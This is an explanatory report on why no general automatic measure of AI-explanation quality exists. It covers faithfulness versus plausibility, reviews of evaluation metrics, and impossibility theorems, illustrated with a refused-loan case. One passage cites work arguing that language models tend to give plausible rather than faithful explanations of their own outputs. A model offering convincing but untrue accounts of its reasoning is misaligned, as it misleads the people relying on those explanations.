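# Why there is still no general automatic way to measure the quality of AI explanations

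## What measuring an explanation automatically would involve

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Many of these models are hard to understand by inspecting them directly. A deep neural network, for example, reaches a decision using millions of learned numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Researchers therefore build explanation methods, which are procedures that take a model and one of its outputs and produce an explanation, such as a heatmap over an image, a list of weighted factors or a paragraph of text.

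*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, points out that two methods can produce conflicting explanations of the same decision by the same model. It adds that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. People need to tell good explanations from bad ones, but doing this by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for scores that a computer can calculate.

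### Five explanations of one refused loan

A 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account applies for a loan. The bank's model computes a score from these facts and her credit record, and the bank turns her down because the score is below its threshold. The age and sums come from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), which studies what applicants read into the explanations they receive. The woman or the bank could receive any of five main kinds of explanation.

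A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. Hers might assign −0.30 to the account balance, −0.10 to income and +0.02 to age. If the model takes in 23 facts about each applicant, the explanation is a list of 23 numbers.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. In this case, a balance of $14,000 would have secured the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). If *f* gives the model's score, *t* is the bank's threshold and *x* is the applicant's data, a counterfactual is another data point *x′* with *f(x′)* ≥ *t*, and the ideal one is as close to *x* as possible. Someone has to choose how to measure closeness, which includes deciding whether $10,000 more in savings is a smaller change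 than $5,000 more in salary. One refusal can also have many counterfactuals.

A concept explanation uses ideas broader than single inputs, usually extracted from the model's internal layers. The applicant might learn that "short credit history" weighed against her, where the model had combined several facts about her accounts. The categories of the American FICO credit score are about this broad. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists five of them with their weights. A borrower's record of paying on time counts for 35% of the score, and the amount she owes counts for 30%. How long she has had credit counts for 15%, while new borrowing and the variety of her credit count for 10% each.

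A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the complicated one, either for all applicants or only for those like her. Chen and colleagues' own system produces something close to this, a rule that covers past cases. In her case, the rule is that the complicated model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose accounts averaged under 48 months on file. They call such a rule a summary because it shows a pattern in the model's predictions without reproducing the calculation behind them.

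Finally, a language model could write her a paragraph of reasons. Dembinsky and colleagues count text as a separate kind of explanation only if a model generated its content, so a form letter that puts a feature attribution into words still counts as a feature attribution.

The five explanations are of the same decision, but they take different forms: a list of numbers, an altered application, a set of weighted ideas, a small program and a piece of prose. A general measure of quality would have to handle all of them.

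### Properties and metrics

A property is a quality that an explanation may have, and a metric is a computable score used as a proxy for a property. The table lists four properties that come up constantly, each with one of many possible metrics.

| Property | Meaning | In the loan case | A possible metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How accurately the explanation reflects what the model did | The balance really did pull her score down | Replace the balance with a typical value and record how far the score moves |
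| Plausibility | How well the explanation agrees with what people expect | A loan officer would find the reasons sensible | Overlap with the factors that loan officers marked as important |
| Stability | How little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | An applicant who earns $50,100 gets the same reasons | Distance between the two applicants' explanations |
| Compactness | How short or sparse the explanation is | She reads about three factors and not 23 | Number of factors with a weight other than zero |

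Two metrics for the same property can give opposite results. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone whose balance or savings are too low, and an applicant is refused when both are. An explanation of the refusal lists only her balance. One common metric for faithfulness removes the factors that the explanation ranks highest and gives a high score if the output changes a lot. The explanation fails this test because her savings alone are enough for a refusal. A companion metric keeps only the top-ranked factors and gives a high score if the output stays the same. The explanation passes this test because her balance alone is also enough for a refusal. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what it means for a factor to matter, so a claim that an explanation "scored well on faithfulness" is incomplete unless it specifies the metric.

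### Faithfulness and plausibility

The most troublesome distinction is between an explanation that is true of the model and one that sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confuse the two, and showed that an explanation can have either quality without the other.

Lending provides a real example of a faithful explanation that looks wrong. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that ships goods before collecting payment. The shop screened customers partly by their "digital footprint", ten variables such as the type of device, the time of day and whether the customer mistyped their email address. These seemingly trivial details predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau's score did, scoring 69.6% against 68.3%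 on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Customers with their own name in their email address were 30% less likely to default.

If a lender scored our applicant on those ten variables alone, a faithful explanation might be that she mistyped her email address, and she would reasonably suspect a fault in the system. A letter giving her income as the reason would satisfy her, but it would be false because income is not one of the ten variables.

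For American lenders, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, addresses how to explain a credit refusal. *Comment for 1002.9* requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. On compactness, it states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who barely passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons can identify different factors for the same refusal.

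Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot spot an unfaithful explanation by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not need the explanation. They also argue that measuring whether explanations improve people's work does not test faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to distrust the model, and their performance would rise, although the highlighting reflects nothing about how the model reached its answer. If they are right, human ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, however carefully researchers collect them, so there is a reason to automate the measurement of faithfulness besides saving money.

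The problem is more serious for text explanations, because fluent prose is persuasive whatever its source. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that large language models tend to give plausible explanations, and suggests that training on human preferences may discourage faithful ones.

Even a correct explanation can mislead. In an example from Günther and colleagues, the applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that the target will still hold when she is two years older and that saving more than $14,000 could not hurt, but the counterfactual guarantees neither. In a decision tree the researchers trained on German credit data, the advice to raise savings to 100 marks held only as long as the applicant did not open a checking account. The counterfactual was accurate for the exact data point it described, but an applicant who acted on it in an ordinary way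 could still be refused again.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use, and most later work follows this scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation gives explanations to the professionals who would use them and measures how well they do their real work. For lending, the two researchers imagine a set of possible discrimination cases in which a system's output has to help a lawyer. Such a study directly tests the system at its intended task. However, it takes experts' time and careful design, and its result may hold only for that one application.

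In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified version of the task. They might choose the better of two explanations, use an applicant's details and an explanation to predict whether the model refused the loan, or work out what the applicant would have to change to get a different decision. This costs less and allows larger samples, but the task differs somewhat from the real job.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Instead, a program computes a formally defined proxy for the quality of an explanation. This is by far the cheapest level of evaluation, but Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that it fits best where experiments with people have already validated the proxy. They listed as an open problem which proxies suit which real applications. Researchers now use automatic measures more widely than such validation supports. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating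 Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes these measures as the dominant approach in the literature and warns that a good score does not always mean that an explanation is useful or correct.

### What "automated" and "generalisable" require

An evaluation is automated in the strict sense if a program scores each new explanation without help from a person, whether a rater or an expert who marks the right answer for each new case. People may still design the metric and test it beforehand.

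A score generalises if it keeps its meaning when circumstances change. Say that a metric gives the applicant's feature attribution 0.8.

- The bank installs a new model whose scores spread over a wider range. A metric that records how far the score moves will now return bigger numbers for explanations that are no better.
- The data change from tables to images. A program can grey out part of a picture, but a bank balance has no obvious blank value, and a balance of zero is itself a warning sign.
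- The bank switches to another kind of explanation. Compactness is a count of factors for an attribution, of branches for a tree and of words for a text, and no exchange rate connects them. Doshi-Velez and Kim raised the same difficulty when they asked how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples.
- The domain changes. A doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while an investigator of discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. The same length is a defect for one and harmless for the other.
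- The reader changes, or wants something else. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three aims for the person affected: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a better result next time. A savings target helps with a new application but does little for an applicant who suspects that the model penalised her age.

Researchers have achieved several weaker goals. A program can check whether a counterfactual works by running the model once on the altered application. Quantus, a software library, computes more than 30 metrics, though Dembinsky and colleagues list it as limited to feature attributions. Companies also score explanations automatically every day. For *ExCritique* (2026), a tool for inspecting such scores, researchers interviewed nine practitioners. Those from industry said automated judges were almost always their default for open-ended text. Participants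 also said that there is no single definition of a good explanation, and that the scores are hard to interpret and verify.

This report examines the claim that, although computers can score explanations, no automatic procedure can measure how good an explanation is across models, domains and users. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto of 27 open problems, that the field lacks metrics that are "generally applicable across studies, contexts, and settings". The field still lacks such metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics have a threshold for a good score and that researchers have not agreed on how to combine them. In November 2026, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* described even faithfulness by itself as "an open validation problem".

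Researchers disagree about whether to expect a general automatic measure. The manifesto treats it as work to be done, and cites Quantus and CLEVR-XAI, a set of test images with known answers, as progress to extend. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls it unreasonable to judge all explanations by universal metrics, since they serve different goals. Jacovi and Goldberg take a middle position, hoping for degrees of faithfulness that hold for particular models, tasks or groups of similar inputs. The answer depends largely on whether quality is a property of the explanation alone or of how well it suits somebody's purpose. If it depends on the purpose, a program would need information about that purpose as well as the model and the explanation.

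Three obstacles recur in this debate. First, an explanation can have many properties, and improving one may worsen another. For example, a shorter list of reasons may leave out factors that the model used. Second, requirements differ between domains. Third, many metrics are case-specific, meaning they make sense for only one explanation type, data type, task or domain.

Literature reviews show how many properties and metrics researchers have proposed, and theorems show why there is often no single correct explanation to score against. Experiments then test the metrics by comparing them with one another, with known answers and with what people can do with the explanations. Studies in particular professions and attempts to combine metrics show how widely those results apply. Research on language models, as explainers and as graders, then examines the newest candidate for a general method.

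## Literature reviews: how many properties and metrics have been proposed

Researchers usually publish a new metric in the same paper as a new explanation method, and they name it as they like. A keyword search therefore misses many metrics, so counting them requires reading the papers. Several groups have done this, and their lists range from seven properties to nearly 250, partly because they disagree about when two names mean the same thing and which qualities belong on the list.

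### Twelve properties, or seven

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found 606 papers and kept 361, of which 312 introduced an explanation method. They condensed the theoretical literature on good explanations into twelve properties, which they called Co-12 because each name begins with "Co". The last column of the table shows the nearest counterpart in the shorter list by Dembinsky and colleagues, which is for metrics that need no human participants.

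| Co-12 property | Meaning | Counterpart in Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true of the model (faithfulness) | Fidelity |
| Completeness | It covers all of what the model did | Fidelity |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Consistency |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations (stability) | Continuity |
| Contrastivity | It accounts for this outcome as opposed to another | Plausibility |
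| Covariate complexity | It uses factors that a person can understand | Parsimony |
| Compactness | It is short | Parsimony |
| Composition | Its format and organisation make it clear | None |
| Confidence | It includes an accurate measure of certainty | None |
| Context | It suits the reader's needs and expertise | Plausibility (mostly) |
| Coherence | It agrees with what people already know and believe (plausibility) | Plausibility |
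| Controllability | The reader can correct it or interact with it | None |

Dembinsky and colleagues add two properties of their own. Coverage is whether every decision gets an explanation, and efficiency is mainly how long an explanation takes to compute.

Dembinsky and colleagues list seven properties rather than twelve partly because they merged some. Correctness and completeness, for instance, are hard to separate in practice, because an explanation that omits an important factor also misrepresents the model. Composition, confidence and controllability have no counterpart among the seven, and composition and controllability were left out largely because a program cannot measure them. Plausibility covers most of context, but not the needs of particular readers, which Dembinsky and colleagues considered too subjective for any proxy.

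Le, Nauta and colleagues, in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, found the same gap in 2023 when they catalogued 86 metrics in 17 software toolkits. No toolkit had a metric for any of those four properties, or for covariate complexity. The literature contains a few attempts to measure them, such as scoring a counterfactual by how hard its advice would be to follow, but the toolkits did not include these. The shorter list therefore shows what programs can score and is not a complete account of what makes an explanation good.

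Even the measurable properties get uneven attention. Of the 312 papers that introduced a method, 58% evaluated it with numbers, while 33% offered only examples that looked convincing. An older review of 381 papers, cited by Stefanowski, found that only 5% focused on evaluation in any depth. Practice has probably improved since then, although some of the rise may be due to Nauta and colleagues' choice of selective conferences. Most papers that evaluated their method with numbers measured only one or two of the twelve properties, and 73 measured exactly one, often coherence, which is not evidence of faithfulness.

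### More than 400 metrics in 41 families

To count metrics, Dembinsky and colleagues searched three databases for surveys, then followed the references back to the papers where each metric first appeared. They reviewed 1,459 papers, read 866 in full and kept 362 that proposed an original metric or a variant of one. These papers contained more than 400 metrics. The reviewers merged those that worked in similar ways and measured the same property into 41 families.

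Faithfulness has the most metric families, with 18 that target it directly and another three that do so in part. Plausibility has 12, coverage and consistency have two each, and efficiency has one. Dembinsky and colleagues take the range of faithfulness metrics as evidence that researchers have no accepted way to quantify it, whereas efficiency can be measured with a clock.

Three families account for about 45% of all the references: comparing explanations with known answers (119 references), removing the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest (75), and measuring the explanation's size (51). The median family has five references, and eight families have one.

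### One name for several metrics, and several names for one property

The word "consistency" shows how confusing the names have become. Nauta and colleagues use it mainly to mean that identical inputs get identical explanations. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022), which compared fifteen surveys, records "consistency" as a name for a different requirement, that non-identical inputs should not get identical explanations. Its table lists Nauta and colleagues' requirement as "stability", a word most other researchers use for similar inputs rather than identical ones.

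Software toolkits give "consistency" further meanings. According to Le and colleagues' classification, the "Consistency" metric in Quantus tests whether an explanation still holds for a slightly different input. The Shapash metric with the same name compares explanations from different methods, and the XAI-Eval one tests whether two models that always give the same outputs also get the same explanations. If a software vendor told the bank in the loan example that its explanations scored 0.9 for consistency, the bank would not know which of these the vendor had measured.

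It is just as common for one property to have several names. Faithfulness is also called fidelity, truthfulness, correctness and descriptive accuracy, and stability is also called continuity and robustness. Participants at a 2025 seminar on evaluation at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, warned against the word "faithfulness" because it suggests belief or trust. In the seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly use "fidelity" instead.

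Reviewers who agree on what a metric does can also disagree about what it measures. One test shuffles the labels in the training data, trains a new model on the result and checks that the explanations change. Nauta and colleagues classify it as a test of contrastivity, while Dembinsky and colleagues classify it as a test of fidelity. Developers whose method passes could therefore credit it with either quality, depending on which review they read.

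In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) found both naming problems across eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025. They also found that researchers often introduce a metric without stating which property it should measure, and they propose a standard form for stating this. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025), another systematic review, attributes the difficulty of comparing methods to the lack of standard formal definitions for terms such as soundness, completeness and stability, and supplies its own.

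*Position* (2026), a critique of the field's foundations, traces the problem to an earlier disagreement among researchers over what counts as an explanation. The 34 responses to its survey of researchers and practitioners named 40 different explanation methods. Feature attribution alone received 24 mentions, spread over 16 methods.

### How much of the variety is only vocabulary

Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth reported the highest count of properties when he presented early results from a literature review at the Dagstuhl seminar. In 160 publications, he found nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating explainable AI systems. He noted that many of the terms were synonyms or overlapped.

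Dembinsky and colleagues' merging partly supports the objection that this variety is mostly a matter of naming. They reduced more than 400 metrics to 41 families, and many of the metrics within a family differed only in their settings or in details of the dataset. Counts of 250 properties or 400 metrics therefore overstate the number of separate ideas.

Even after merging, different families of faithfulness metrics often perform different calculations on different kinds of explanation. To test a feature attribution, a program can remove the top-ranked factors and measure how the model's output changes. To test a surrogate, it counts how often the surrogate and the model give the same answer. Giving these tests the same name would not make them interchangeable, because a decision tree used as a surrogate has no ranked list of factors to remove, and a list of weights from a feature attribution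 does not always yield a prediction to compare.

Speith also distinguished between evaluating whether somebody understands the explanation, the output or the model. These would remain different questions even if researchers standardized their terms. The refused loan applicant could fully understand the sentence "your balance was too low" and still not know how the model weighs balances against income.

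The figure of 41 may be too low for someone choosing a metric, because small differences within a family of metrics can matter. Gipiškis and Kurasova give the example of a popular metric that removes the most important parts of an image one by one. Its score depends heavily on what replaces the missing parts, such as black pixels or a realistic filling. Two researchers who choose different replacements could therefore reach different conclusions, even if they use the same family.

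### Few metrics fit every kind of explanation

Dembinsky and colleagues also recorded which of the five main types of explanation each family suits. Nineteen of the 41 families suit only one type, while 15 suit all five and so seem at first like a basis for a general measure.

That figure includes uses that the reviewers thought possible but had not seen. According to their catalogue, researchers have not applied any of the fifteen to all five types. The fifteen also tend to measure less contentious qualities, such as an explanation's size, the time it takes to compute and how much it changes when the input changes slightly. Only three are meant to measure faithfulness directly.

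Two of those three are randomisation tests. One is the test with shuffled labels, and the other scrambles the model's internal numbers and checks that the explanation changes. Nauta and colleagues describe passing the second as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. If the applicant's explanation stayed the same after the bank scrambled its model, it could not have depended on what the model had learned, but an explanation that changed might still have been wrong to begin with. The faithfulness tests that transfer most easily between types of explanation are therefore better for detecting bad methods than for measuring how good a method is.

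Text explanations have the least coverage. The reviewers, who last searched the databases in January 2025, found that researchers had applied only two of the 41 families to model-generated text. The reviewers thought 15 more could be adapted, but noted that nobody had validated such uses. By comparison, 25 families suit feature attributions.

In the older literature too, Löfström and colleagues could not find a threshold for a good score on any criterion in their fifteen surveys. Without thresholds, a bank could learn that one method scores higher than another but not whether either method's explanations are good enough to send to applicants. As a stopgap, Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing explanations with random ones. This sets a minimum, but a method can score better than random explanations and still be poor.

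### Criteria that involve the reader

Löfström and colleagues sorted the criteria in their surveys into eleven groups, and more than half of the surveys named four of these as important. The first is the performance of the underlying model, which is not a quality of the explanation. Two others, satisfaction with the explanation and appropriate trust, depend on the user. Appropriate trust means that the user can tell the model's correct predictions from its errors and acts accordingly. The fourth is fidelity, the only one that a program could in principle score from the model and the explanation.

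Their remedy is to compare all explanation methods by appropriate trust, the share of predictions that users rightly accept or reject. This share means much the same thing whether users saw a heatmap or a paragraph, so it would be a step towards a general measure. It would not be automatic, though, because each new method would have to be tested on a new group of participants.

The Dagstuhl participants made a similar complaint about an existing taxonomy of criteria, which they found too heavily focused on technical aspects. Among the criteria they considered missing or poorly defined were:

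- trust and reliance, including whether trust is at the right level
- the joint performance of the person and the AI system
- situational awareness, or how well the person grasps what is going on
- mental effort
- satisfaction, both with the explanation and with the system
- the number of explanations or interactions a person needs
- accessibility, and whether the user can modify the explanation

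They did not want these to replace technical measures, and thought researchers should check fidelity and stability first, because there is little point in asking people about an explanation that is wrong. They also thought the right choice of metrics depends on the use. For an auditor examining a system, they ranked fidelity and coverage among the most important metrics and considered the joint performance of person and machine irrelevant. For a nurse deciding which patient gets the last intensive care bed, they ranked joint performance first.

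Measuring such things takes experiments with people, which are uncommon. Nauta and colleagues found that 22% of the papers that introduced a method included a user study, and this share stayed roughly constant over the years. Fewer than a quarter of those studies, or about one paper in twenty overall, involved experts in the relevant field.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had a title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out.

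The two figures differ so much largely because the researchers counted differently. Nauta and colleagues read the main text of each paper, while Suh and colleagues searched for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" to choose which papers to read. Their published search terms do not include "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment, so 0.7% is best treated as a lower limit. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine in ten such papers, the true share would be only 7%.

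Many of the experiments in the reviewed papers were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others only asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable.

### Counting metrics and testing them

Dembinsky and colleagues catalogued metrics without running them. They caution that the number of metrics for a property is a poor guide to how well it can be measured, since one strong metric may be more useful than many weak ones. They looked for original proposals, not for how often people used them, so the number of references is no better a guide. A family with a single reference may be as sound as the one with 119.

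A review can show that researchers have measured faithfulness in at least 18 ways and have hardly begun to measure text, but it cannot show whether any of the 18 metrics works. Testing them requires explanations whose quality is known by other means, and there may not always be a single correct explanation to compare them with.

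## Theoretical results: why there is often no single correct explanation to score against

A bank can test its lending model by comparing the predictions with a record of who defaulted. Testing the model's explanations the same way would require a record of correct explanations. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that no such record exists for black-box models, and that this limits what anyone can learn about both the explanations and the metrics used to score them.

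### Checking a metric without knowing the right answer

If a model predicts *ŷ* and the true outcome is *y*, the prediction error is the difference between them, and anyone who has the label *y* can calculate it. Similarly, the error of an explanation *ê* is its difference from the correct explanation *e*, but nobody knows *e* if the model is too complicated to understand. Researchers therefore score *ê* indirectly, for instance by removing inputs and watching the output. To find out whether such a metric is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure, they would have to compare its scores with the true quality of some explanations, which again requires knowing *e*.

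Researchers can still check whether a metric is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results under similar conditions. The score should hardly change when a tiny change to the input leaves the prediction the same, but it should change a lot when someone scrambles the model. Hedström and colleagues built a tool called MetaQuantus for these checks. But a reliable metric can still be invalid, just as a bathroom scale that always adds five kilograms gives consistent but wrong readings.

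To get around this problem, researchers can create data in which they decide which features matter. Hedström and colleagues point out that a model trained on such data may still rely on something else, so only perfect knowledge of the model would supply truly correct explanations. In some cases, even perfect knowledge of the model is not enough to supply them.

### Three correct answers about two simple models

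Two hypothetical banks use models simple enough for anyone to read. Each model has two inputs, one for whether an applicant's income is high enough and one for whether her savings are (1 if so, 0 if not). Model A approves her if either is high enough, and model B only if both are. One applicant has enough of both, so both models approve her and output 1. The baseline is an applicant with too little of both, for whom both models output 0. How important was the approved applicant's income to each model's decision?

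One approach is to remove her income and see how the output changes. Model A still approves her because of her savings, so its output doesn't change. Model B refuses her, so its output changes by 1. Another approach is to start from the baseline and add only her income, which raises model A's output by 1 and leaves model B's unchanged.

A third approach is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Add the inputs to the baseline one at a time, record how much the output changes when income arrives, and average this over every possible order. In general, for *d* inputs, the Shapley value of input *j* is

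*φⱼ* = Σ [ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*J* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*J*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *J* of other inputs, and *v*(*J*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *J* are present. With two inputs there are only two orders, each with a weight of ½. In model A, income adds 1 if it arrives before savings and 0 if it arrives after, for an average of 0.5. In model B, it adds 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, which also averages 0.5. The same calculation gives savings 0.5 in both models.

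| Measure of her income's importance | Model A (either is enough) | Model B (needs both) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output after removing it | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in output after adding it to the baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All six numbers are correct. Removal tests whether her income was necessary, addition tests whether it was sufficient, and the Shapley value measures its average contribution. Each method uses a different meaning of "important", and studying the models more closely would not show which meaning is the right one.

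The Shapley values also do not show the difference that would matter most to her. If she lost her job, model A would still approve her and model B would not, yet both banks could send her the same explanation, with 0.5 for income and 0.5 for savings.

The same ambiguity affects metrics. Infidelity, a faithfulness metric, uses the sum of the removed inputs' weights to predict the change in output, then squares the error. If it removes one input at a time, the best attribution is (0, 0) for model A and (1, 1) for model B. If it removes both inputs at once, any two weights that add up to 1 get a perfect score, including (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewrites infidelity and other faithfulness criteria in a common form with three components, which makes choices like this one explicit. A rewritten criterion must rank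 every pair of explanations exactly as the original does.

### Attributions that fit opposite behaviours

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a large class of models that includes neural networks of moderate size. Their main theorem applies to attribution methods with two mathematical properties.

- **Completeness:** the weights add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs. In the example above, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 − 0.
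- **Linearity:** if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the weight it would have on its own.

Many people see these properties as reasons to trust a method. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, has both. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the input.

The theorem also requires that the features vary continuously and that some of the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Most importantly, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Linear models are not that flexible, and these methods work for them.

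The proof is easiest to follow for a model whose score depends only on income. Suppose the applicant's score is 0.6 and would rise if she earned a little more. By completeness, the weight of income is 0.6 minus the average score over the baseline. We can change that average by changing the model only for incomes far from hers. If the average becomes 0.1, the weight is 0.5; if it becomes 0.6, the weight is 0; and if it becomes 0.9, the weight is −0.3. The weight can therefore take any value while the scores for incomes near hers stay the same. The same is true of a model whose score would fall if she earned more, so her income can have the same weight in two models that would justify opposite advice.

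Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the applicant. If sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule is guaranteed to recognise each behaviour correctly, then specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, so the rule cannot be guaranteed to do better than flipping a coin. The theorem covers whether raising a feature would help or hurt, which is the question in recourse, and whether the model responds to a feature at all.

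A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so a method that lacks one might still work on the models people actually train. To test this, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tried to answer both questions from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that examine only nearby inputs, such as taking the model's slope, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

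A method can therefore pass an exact mathematical test, such as completeness, and still not help an applicant decide what to do. There is also no fixed ranking of methods. The slope reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change would affect the output, which SHAP cannot guarantee, but the slope may fail for the larger changes applicants usually consider.

### Useful advice that has to jump

Stability and usefulness for recourse both seem desirable, so a general score would probably reward both. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models no attribution method can provide both.

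Their definition of recourse is generous. They treat an attribution as a direction in which to change the input, and call it "recourse sensitive" if the person could get a good enough result by moving some distance in that direction without exceeding the limits of what she can change. If no change she can make would help, any attribution is acceptable. They call an attribution method robust if it is continuous, meaning that its output never jumps when the input changes gradually.

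The theorem holds for any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after a person changes their input, such as being approved or raising a score by a set amount. The goal must be reachable but not already met, and people must be able to change their inputs to some extent. Under these conditions, there is always a continuous model for which every attribution method fails to provide recourse or fails to be robust.

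A hypothetical lender gives each applicant a score of *x*², where *x* is how far the requested loan is above or below a middle size. Applicants want to raise their score by 0.5 and can change *x* by at most 1. Anyone below −0.25 can succeed only by asking for a smaller loan, and anyone above 0.25 only by asking for a larger one. Between those points, either change works. A useful attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it varies continuously, it must equal zero somewhere in between, and an applicant at that point gets no advice even though either change would work.

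Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. If a model refuses everyone inside a circle and approves everyone outside, the shortest way out depends on which side of the centre an applicant is on. Two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of the centre should get opposite advice. A stability metric would penalise this difference, although both pieces of advice are correct.

Such conflicts can arise once a squared term is added to a linear model. They don't arise in linear models, or more generally when the approved cases form a convex region (one without dents or holes), because there is then only one smallest change that would get each refused applicant approved. Another way to avoid them is to give people every direction that would work, since a set of options can change gradually even if the best single option jumps. But those explanations would be longer and would score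 worse for compactness. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority when a person wants to change a decision. An auditor comparing how a bank treats similar applicants might prefer stability, and a score that combined recourse and stability would have to favour one of them.

### One model or all the models like it

Researchers also use "stable" for explanations that stay the same when someone retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. If a bank trains its model 20 times on the same data with different random seeds, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. The reason the bank gives a refused applicant would then depend on chance.

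They proved that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking of them can meet three requirements at once:

- It is faithful, so a feature that a model relies on more always ranks higher.
- It is the same for every retrained model.
- It decides every pair of features, with no ties.

The proof assumes only that when two features are correlated, such as income and debt ratio, training can produce some models that rely more on the first and others that rely more on the second. A ranking without ties must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is the same for every model, it is not faithful to the models that rely more on debt ratio. The researchers checked the theorem by computer in the proof language Lean. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

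Their solution is to average the attributions of 25 or more retrained models and accept ties between features that training treats as interchangeable. The average is stable, but it no longer describes the model that refused the applicant. The theorem still allows a faithful ranking of the features in the one model a bank has chosen, but it shows that the most important feature in that model may not be the most important across models of its kind. A regulator reviewing a refusal needs the ranking for the deployed model, while a researcher studying what predicts default would want the ranking across models.

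### What the reader already knows

A correct explanation may also tell the reader nothing new. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, a perfectly faithful but useless explanation that only repeats the model's prediction.

The paper's definition of an informative explanation starts with all the models that the reader considers possible. Learning the prediction rules out some of these models, and an informative explanation also rules out some pattern of predictions for other people. The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, proves that common explanations are uninformative if the reader cannot assume that the model is simple. SHAP, for example, is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP values for one applicant depend only on the model's average output and its output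 for inputs that share at least one value with hers. A deep enough tree can give any finite group of other people any predictions while leaving her SHAP values unchanged. If the reader knows that the tree has at most *K* levels, and therefore at most 2^*K* different outputs, the SHAP values do rule out some pattern of predictions.

Counterfactuals follow a similar pattern. In the earlier loan example, if the model is complicated, an applicant who is told that $14,000 would have been enough still can't tell whether $14,001 would have been. If the bank guarantees that the suggested change was the nearest one that would have worked, the explanation is informative even for a complicated model, because the applicant also learns that every smaller change would have failed. The usual search programs can't offer this guarantee.

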